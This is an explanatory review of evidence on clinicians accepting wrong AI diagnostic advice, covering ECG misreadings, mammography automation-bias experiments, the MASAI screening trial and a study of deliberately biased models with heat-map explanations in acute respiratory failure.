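# When clinicians accept a wrong AI diagnosis: the evidence on diagnostic error and patient harm

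## How wrong AI advice becomes a wrong diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for example by suggesting a likely diagnosis, marking an area on an image or issuing an alert. Hospitals and clinics use it partly to reduce diagnostic error. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites estimates that about 5% of adults in US outpatient care, or 12 million people a year, are misdiagnosed or have a diagnosis missed, and that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables some 795,000 people in the country each year. But the software also makes errors, and a clinician who trusts it can accept an error they would not have made alone.

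Most of the research concerns three kinds of tool. An image reader marks findings on a scan or video, for example by showing a radiologist a box around a small white spot on a screening mammogram. A risk alert runs in the background of the patient record and appears when a risk score passes a threshold. A familiar example is the warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An LLM adviser uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A family doctor might type in the history of a patient with chest pain and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each.

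These tools vary in how much they help. Sánchez reports that in a large Swedish trial of mammography screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. One sepsis model already in use in hospitals scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an LLM that newer models have long overtaken, scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. The tools also make different kinds of errors. An image reader may mark healthy tissue or miss a tumour, and an alert may fire for a healthy patient or fail to fire for a sick one. An LLM may produce a fluent, well-argued paragraph in favour of the wrong disease.

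### From output to injury

A wrong AI output leads to patient harm only if the clinician accepts it, treatment follows from it or a needed treatment is left out, every later check misses the error, and the treatment or omission injures the patient. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes much the same sequence for health software in general, from use of the system through information, decision and care to the patient's outcome. Coiera adds that a result at one step need not carry over to the next, and that events usually become rarer along the chain while each one matters more.

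Software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, is much older than today's AI, so researchers have been able to trace the effects of its errors on patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined 988 patients across all primary care centres in one Swedish region. The computer had labelled their ECGs as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two rhythm disorders that raise the risk of stroke and are often treated with blood thinners. Experts re-read the tracings and found 89 of the labels wrong. Patient records showed how the doctor had interpreted the ECG in 77 of those cases. The doctor corrected the computer in 41 and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need. The records showed no major bleed in any of the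 twelve, and a follow-up visit or the regional anticoagulation service later corrected the diagnosis in five.

Roughly one in six of the traceable computer errors led to a wrong course of blood thinners, and none led to a recorded major injury. But the study was too small to be likely to detect such harm, even if the risk was real. Lindow and colleagues give the usual rate of major bleeding on these drugs as about 3 to 4 per 100 patients per year. At that rate, twelve patients treated for a full year would be expected to have about 0.4 major bleeds in total.

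In an older hospital study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) identified 382 patients whose ECGs a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. The ordering physician did not correct the error in 92 of them, about a quarter, compared with nearly half in the Swedish clinics. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate drugs, and 43 were given a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's mistake. Such a diagnosis can stay on a patient's record for years, and later doctors may base treatment on it.

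### What each kind of study can measure

Few studies cover the whole chain. Most take one or two links, and which links depends on the design.

A vignette study gives clinicians written patient cases. The experimenters usually decide when the advice is wrong, often by inserting errors on purpose (planted errors), so the study can't show how often the tool errs in practice. It does measure well whether clinicians accept the advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot with mostly nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them, which a questionnaire about trust would have missed.

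Vignette and simulation studies can also measure what the clinician would do next, which does not always follow from the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents on breast images with misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had put the image in the correct category of suspicion, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate, an error that scoring only the category would have missed.

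In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images or cases, commonly once without the AI and once with it. This design can measure both the tool's errors on that set and the clinicians' response to them, but the set rarely matches the mix of cases in ordinary practice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images. The set excluded completely normal ears, which make up a large share of those examined in a real clinic. A changed diagnosis can also easily be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Across 1,300 readings, 46 correct diagnoses became wrong at the second session, three months after the first. The AI had agreed with the reader's original, correct answer in 33 of those cases and disagreed in only 13. Bad advice cannot explain the 33, because the same person can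 interpret the same image differently on a second reading.

Only studies in working clinics, such as those of an AI safety check in Kenyan primary care, can measure treatment, later checks and injury. They need very large numbers of patients because injury is rare, and even then they may not measure the final harm. The Swedish mammography trial analysed nearly 106,000 women. According to Sánchez, it showed that cancers surfacing between screening rounds were no more common with AI support than without, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A trial that compares average outcomes can also hide individual injuries, because patients whom the AI helped offset those it harmed. Finding the harmed patients requires reviewing cases one by one, as Lindow and colleagues did.

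### Automation bias and how to count it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They overlook signs of an error, or they believe the system is better than they are. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because the printout wrongly lists atrial fibrillation. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the tool drew no box around it.

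The concept of automation bias comes from aviation, and medicine was slow to test it directly. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. It noted that most studies found better overall performance with decision support but often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the full numbers. Out of 13,821 papers, 74 studies qualified for the review, and only four were similar enough to pool. When the software was wrong, clinicians who saw its output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians without it. The pooled risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with the software's output (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

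That figure is dated. It comes from four studies published between 1995 and 2009, three of computer-read ECGs and one of nurses checking drug orders. Few of the healthcare studies in the review stated how accurate the software was. The 42% in the comparison group is still instructive, because those clinicians went wrong on the same cases without seeing any bad advice, which suggests that cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too.

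A recent experiment with a modern tool had similar results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis as their own in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it on their screen (57%). In other consultations the AI's suggestions were hidden, and doctors still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference may be due to chance, because the study was small. Counting all 29 matches as blind acceptance would very probably be an overcount, since doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the AI's suggestion.

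The count is cleaner when clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. A correct diagnosis that they then change to a wrong one is a harmful reversal. Goddard found four such studies, in which harmful reversals made up 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found about 7% among pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. These percentages are hard to compare because they are calculated over all cases, including the many in which the advice was right and could not cause a harmful reversal. A more accurate tool therefore lowers the percentage even if clinicians are just as likely to accept wrong advice.

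Two other rates avoid this problem by counting only cases where the clinician and the AI disagree and one of them is right. The adoption rate is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The resistance rate is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Some papers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. A clinician who always defers to the AI has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

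### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how the two rates combine. In 1,000 cases, a clinician working alone is right in 800. The AI is right in 160 of the 200 cases the clinician gets wrong, and wrong in 60 of the 800 the clinician gets right. The example sets both rates at 65%, close to what *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured among dermatology physicians. For simplicity, it also assumes that the clinician never changes an answer the AI agrees with, and never finds the right answer when both were wrong.

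| Before the advice | Cases | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, AI right | 740 | 740 | 0 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 160 | 104 | 56 |
| Clinician wrong, AI wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 883 | 117 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 88.3% when the clinician uses the AI. That net gain hides 21 patients who would have been diagnosed correctly without the tool and are now misdiagnosed. They are different people from the 104 who gained a correct diagnosis. In another 56 cases in the table, the clinician rejected a correct AI answer, so ignoring good advice left more patients misdiagnosed than following bad advice did. The AI alone was right in 900 cases, which is more than the clinician and AI achieved together. A clinician who copied its every answer would also reach 90%, but would lose all 60 of the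 correct diagnoses that the clinician alone would have made where the AI was wrong, instead of 21.

When does the advice do more good than harm? Write *G* for the cases where the clinician is wrong and the AI right (160 here), *L* for the cases where the clinician is right and the AI wrong (60), *a* for the adoption rate and *r* for the resistance rate. The clinician corrects *a* × *G* errors and loses (1 − *r*) × *L* correct diagnoses. Accuracy improves as long as

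*a* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *L*, or equivalently *G* / *L* > (1 − *r*) / *a*.

In the example, *G* / *L* is 2.67, well above the right-hand side, which is 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54. With the same clinicians and the same 60 dangerous cases, the tool would need to be right in only about 32 of the clinicians' 200 errors to break even.

The condition also shows that the clinician's judgement matters. When the AI is exactly as accurate as the clinician, so that *G* equals *L*, accuracy improves only if *a* + *r* is greater than 1, meaning that the clinician switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A clinician who switches at the same rate either way does not become more accurate by using the tool.

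Studies have found results both above and below break-even. The ear specialists and trainees in the study by Yi and colleagues corrected 384 errors and lost 46 correct diagnoses, including losses unrelated to bad advice. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the experts made 560 estimates with AI help. They corrected 29 wrong estimates and lost 38 right ones, which is below break-even. Their overall performance still improved, which is possible because the task was to estimate a percentage, and an estimate can move closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right.

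All of this treats every diagnosis as worth the same, and that is often false. Let *w* be the harm of losing one correct diagnosis, measured against the benefit of correcting one error. The condition becomes

*a* × *G* > *w* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

The 21 losses outweigh the 104 corrections once *w* exceeds 104 / 21, or just under 5. If the corrected cases are mostly rashes that would have cleared up anyway and the lost ones include heart attacks that the clinician had recognised, *w* could well be higher. Accuracy would be 88.3% whatever the value of *w*. To break even at a *w* of 10 with adoption unchanged, the clinician would need a resistance rate of about 83%.

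The weighting also matters for remedies, since a measure that makes clinicians more sceptical of bad advice may make them more sceptical of good advice too. A hypothetical warning label might raise resistance from 65% to 85% but cut adoption from 65% to 45%. Lost diagnoses would fall from 21 to 9, but corrections would fall from 104 to 72, so accuracy would drop from 88.3% to 86.3% and the label would be a mistake by that measure. But if each lost diagnosis does five times as much harm as a correction does good, the tool is slightly worse than no tool without the label (104 − 105 = −1) and has a clear net benefit with it (72 − 45 = 27).

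## Mammograms read with wrong AI suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on a common scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The American College of Radiology (ACR) designed it to make reports more uniform and to link each finding to a recommended next step (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, *BI-RADS v2025*, 2026). The categories below come from ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

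| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | Not applicable | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4: Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Tissue sample (biopsy) |
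| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6: Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

A wrong category affects the patient mainly when it changes the next step. Confusing categories 1 and 2 changes nothing, and confusing 4 and 5 changes little, since both lead to a biopsy. But a radiologist who moves a cancer from 4 to 3 may delay the biopsy by six months, and one who moves a harmless finding from 2 to 4 sends a healthy woman for a biopsy.

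### Twelve wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with the help of suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the tool. Of the next 40 mammograms, 12 came with a wrong category.

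| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong than when they were correct. They performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, but the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others with wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily swayed by suggestions of a category that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the study's measure of bias for such suggestions, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

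Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the tool's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. Someone who believes both has good reason to defer to the tool. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists but was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

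### What the experiment can support

The 60-point fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the two groups of images. The experiment can't separate these effects because nobody in it read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on half of the 12 mammograms by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points. If they would have been right on a quarter, the wrong suggestions lowered it by about five.

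A wrong answer did not necessarily match the AI's suggestion, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong category. Even when the suggestion was right, about a fifth of the answers were wrong, so the radiologists were not simply copying it. A resistance rate cannot be calculated from the experiment because the radiologists gave no answer before seeing the suggestion.

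The missing comparison also weakens the finding on experience. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting bad advice, or they may have been better at reading those 12 mammograms. Results on the other mammograms can't distinguish these explanations, because the correct suggestions may have raised the weaker readers to the level of the stronger ones. The very experienced group also had only five people.

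A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion on the 40 mammograms would have been right on 28, or 70%. If the rates in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced group was right on about 62%, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. On average, then, even radiologists with a decade of practice did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion.

The bias could be larger or smaller in a clinic than in this experiment. Frequent errors give an attentive reader many chances to become suspicious, so a tool that errs less often might mislead people more each time it does. But radiologists with five months' experience may not have recognised the errors, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust. Sánchez treats evidence from simulated reading experiments, and from studies without the necessary comparison group, as a signal that needs further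 testing, which seems right here. The experiment gives good reason to think that wrong suggestions make radiologists of all experience levels more likely to err, but it doesn't show by how much.

A larger experiment by several of the same researchers found a similar effect. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists grade each breast on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Participants saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button, but their answers followed wrong suggestions as well as right ones. Some had first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, which made little difference.

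Readers who change a category after AI advice are not always deferring to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, asked radiology residents why they had changed their minds. Their reasons for changing a category were split fairly evenly among three groups: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or the reason was different or unclear. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

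### Cancers the AI did not mark

Dratsch's tool always offered a category, but an AI tool can also mislead by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial tool. The researchers tracked their eye movements both times. They had deliberately included 28 cases in which the tool had made real errors, missing 14 cancers and marking something in 14 healthy cases. In the other 32 cases the tool was right, marking 26 cancers and leaving six healthy cases clear.

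On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this drop is much better evidence of harm than the gap in Dratsch's experiment.

The eye tracking partly explains the missed cancers. On these cases, readers made fewer fixations (brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) with AI than without it, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. That is a drop of about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. A slightly less active search could account for some of the missed cancers, but readers may also have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. The fixation rate covers the whole case, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

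On the 14 healthy cases with false AI marks, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it, even though the tool had put three marks on the image. The tool scored those marks only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

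A general drop in caution could also explain both results. In the second round, readers called fewer of these cases suspicious, whether or not the woman had cancer. All ten had read without AI first, and no comparison group read the set twice without it. If they had become less cautious in general, sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen even if nobody took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. That makes a general change in reading style less likely, but a second unaided reading would have been a better test.

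The set was also unlike routine screening in that 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, compared with well below one in a hundred in practice. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, in comments published by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The readers would therefore probably have found fewer than 71% of these cancers in ordinary work, with or without AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study with a similar limitation, recommends treating results from such sets as relative effects rather than as rates to expect in practice. Hall adds that Taib's readers had little experience with AI support and that the study tested only one company's tool.

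### Why a missing mark can do more damage than a false one

An experienced radiologist can check a false mark, recognise a harmless cyst or overlapping tissue, and move on. But when the tool leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist has to find it without a prompt, on an image that the tool has apparently cleared.

AI marks also change where radiologists look. Researchers in the Netherlands tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammography cases, half of them with cancer, as Technology Networks reported. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that, with AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Accuracy improved in that study, but the same shift in attention is a disadvantage when the tumour is in an area the AI did not flag. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite similar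 research on computer-aided detection, an earlier type of software for marking mammograms, in which radiologists using the software were more likely to miss abnormalities that it had missed.

The two errors also lead to different follow-up. If a radiologist accepts a false mark, the woman returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy. This is frightening and sometimes painful, but the tests usually show that she is healthy. If the radiologist misses a cancer, the woman receives a normal result and no further tests, so the error may go unnoticed until she finds a lump or attends her next screening.

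False alarms can do harm, especially with inexperienced readers, who were swayed most by the too-high suggestions in Dratsch's study. Experience probably protects better against false marks than against missing ones, because it helps a radiologist judge a spot only if they have noticed it. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who similarly wrote that the experienced readers had used good judgement on false marks but had been misled when the AI failed to mark real cancers.

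Less experienced readers may also benefit more when the tool is right. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. A hospital that withheld the tool from its least experienced readers would protect them from some wrong suggestions but could lose much of the benefit. This evidence all comes from reading images, and experience may have a different effect when a physician weighs a diagnosis from ChatGPT.

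### Setting the threshold

A hospital or manufacturer can partly choose which kind of error the tool makes. The software scores each suspicious area and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but puts more marks on healthy tissue.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 have a cancer visible on the mammogram. In this example, readers find 90% of the cancers the AI tool marks and 40% of those it doesn't.

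| Threshold | Cancers marked | Cancers unmarked | Cancers found by readers | Healthy women with a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 6 | 51 | 3,000 |
| High | 48 | 12 | 48 | 1,000 |

The lower threshold finds three more cancers but also puts marks on the images of 2,000 more healthy women. If those marks led readers to call back 2% of these women unnecessarily, 40 would have extra tests, or about 13 for each additional cancer found. Most people would probably accept that trade. In the earlier formula, the harm of missing a cancer has a large weight.

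However, if readers came to distrust a tool that marked so many healthy women, they might also dismiss more of its correct marks. If the share of marked cancers they find fell from 90% to 84%, they would find no more cancers with the lower threshold than with the higher one. Extra marks also take time. In Taib's study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

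Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers prioritize avoiding missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks. Achieving both would take a more accurate tool, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks. The threshold in their study was already low, at 10 on the 0 to 100 scale.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) shows what happened to women when radiologists used a mostly accurate AI tool in routine work, unlike the experiments, which show the possible effects of wrong AI suggestions. Sixteen radiologists took part in the trial. In the control group, two of them read each examination without AI, as is standard in European screening.

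*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a quite different workflow for the other group. A tool called Transpara gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The tool marked suspicious areas only on examinations scoring 8 to 10, about 30% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the marks and switched them on at the end. Two radiologists could discuss difficult cases at a meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

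The designers wanted the score to influence radiologists, expecting a low score to make them less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call this "a beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* trial. The score was informative. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found 72 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a score of 10, and 0.2 per 1,000 among those scoring 1 to 7. It makes sense to take such a score into account, even though it will occasionally mislead.

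The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of AI scores unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers detected than the control group, with almost no increase in false alarms (772 versus 765). It also needed 44% fewer readings.

None of this shows whether readers missed more cancers that the AI had scored as low risk. The most useful measure of that is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared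 with 93. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial met its aim of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did not establish a reduction, because the data are compatible with about a third fewer interval cancers or nearly a fifth more.

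Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Many of the rest may have been invisible or not yet present. If AI support had increased the number of visible cancers that were missed by half, total interval cancers would have risen by only 10% to 15%, and the trial cannot rule out an increase of that size.

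Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Many of the others would presumably have been found later anyway, and some may never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But Sánchez points out that the trial wasn't designed to measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

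### How both results can be true

Taib's study measured what happens to cancers that the AI misses, while MASAI measured the combined effect of its hits and misses. If an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers in a screening programme, and readers' sensitivity for those ten falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's study, readers will miss about three more cancers. The programme will still find more cancers overall if the AI helps readers find four more of the other 90. In Taib's study, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35 in every 100. At that rate, readers would miss about 11 more cancers and would have to find 12 more among the remaining 65 for a net gain. Wrong advice can therefore sway radiologists strongly even when the AI has a large overall benefit, as long as it is seldom wrong about cancers they would have found without it.

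The workflow probably also helped. Hiding the marks until the end encouraged a full search of the image, and examinations with the highest scores had two readers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe earlier research in which poor computer-aided detection did more harm when radiologists had its marks available immediately than when they saw them after their own reading. But MASAI did not compare its workflow with other ways of using the same tool, so it cannot show how much these precautions contributed.

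They offered little protection against a misleadingly low score. About 92% of examinations in the safety analysis scored 1 to 9 and went to a single reader, who could see the score from the start. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 carried no marks, so a radiologist reading one that contained a cancer was in much the same position as Taib's readers. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 such examinations, which suggests there were few to find, but the count leaves out any they missed. MASAI's good result therefore depended heavily on the tool rarely giving a visible cancer a low score.

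Some women may still have been worse off. Radiologists using AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those in the control group found 40. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study did not find that the tool gave lobular cancers lower scores. But an overall gain of 76 detected cancers could hide this kind of loss. A case-by-case review would need the earlier mammogram of each woman with an interval cancer and the score the AI gave it.

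A screening programme can also hide the AI's result from radiologists while they read. In ScreenTrustCAD, another study of breast screening, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had found anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach, which prevents a missing mark from influencing the first two readings. However, radiologists also lose the help of correct marks during their search, and the programme still needs a second reader. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI's 29% rise in detection with rises of 4% to 5% in two earlier studies that used AI differently. They suggest that MASAI's larger rise may be partly due to giving readers the AI's information during the reading, though the studies also used different software.

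The balance could change with time. Detection in MASAI was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues think growing trust in the tool may have contributed to the increase. More trust helps when the AI is right, but it could also make the AI's misses more dangerous, apart from any loss of skill in reading without AI. Lång and colleagues warned that overreliance might develop if AI proved safe. Clauser worries that radiologists used to a reliable tool may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes it less accurate. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients.

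## Explanations from a biased model in acute respiratory failure

Most of the mammography tools produced a category, a score or a mark without explaining it. Explanations might help clinicians catch wrong advice by letting them see when the reasons behind it are bad. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

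Researchers have used explanations before to find that a model relied on bad reasons. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Researchers examined how it worked and found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death, so the model could go wrong if visiting customs changed. Researchers also studied AI models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays, using heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. These researchers set out to investigate the models, whereas a clinician has to notice a bad reason while trying to diagnose a patient.

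### Three planted biases

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether clinicians do notice. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, and gave them vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. These conditions need different treatments and can occur together.

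Each clinician saw nine vignettes with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of the three causes was for each patient. The first two came without AI and set the baseline. The next six included an AI score from 0 to 100 for each cause. The Hospitalist reports that the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Three of the six AI vignettes used scores from a standard model, and in the other three the researchers had biased the score for one cause. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, lists three versions of the bias, and each clinician saw only one. The first always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, and the second always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter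 to the X-ray. Real models can learn similar shortcuts. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women, which therefore rates women as lower risk.

About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

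| Source of the scores | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, about a fifth, and this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. That is a fair reading of the average, but the interval is also compatible with a recovery of nearly two thirds of the loss.

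The tool could still be worth using if biased scores were uncommon. If the table's figures are accurate, the version without heat maps would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% of patients received biased scores, and the limit for the version with heat maps would be about 33%. Both limits are rough because the intervals are wide.

The biased scores mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have, which fits the design because the planted biases raised scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether explanations help when a model misses a disease. Explanations could hardly have helped in that case with this tool, because it showed no heat map for scores of 50 or below.

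### An 80-year-old without pneumonia

The University of Michigan describes one of the biased cases, an X-ray of an older patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score, which was high for this patient. The heat map highlighted features outside the lungs that reflect age, such as bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so bone density is not evidence of it, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

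To catch the error, a clinician had to know that the colours showed what had driven the score, not where the disease was. They then had to notice that the colours lay on bone, conclude that the score was worthless for this patient, and make the diagnosis without it. The colours could show that bone had affected the score, but not that the model was responding to the patient's age. A clinician who thought the colours only roughly marked the chest could have missed the problem. A high score would not have looked strange either, because pneumonia is common enough in people over 80.

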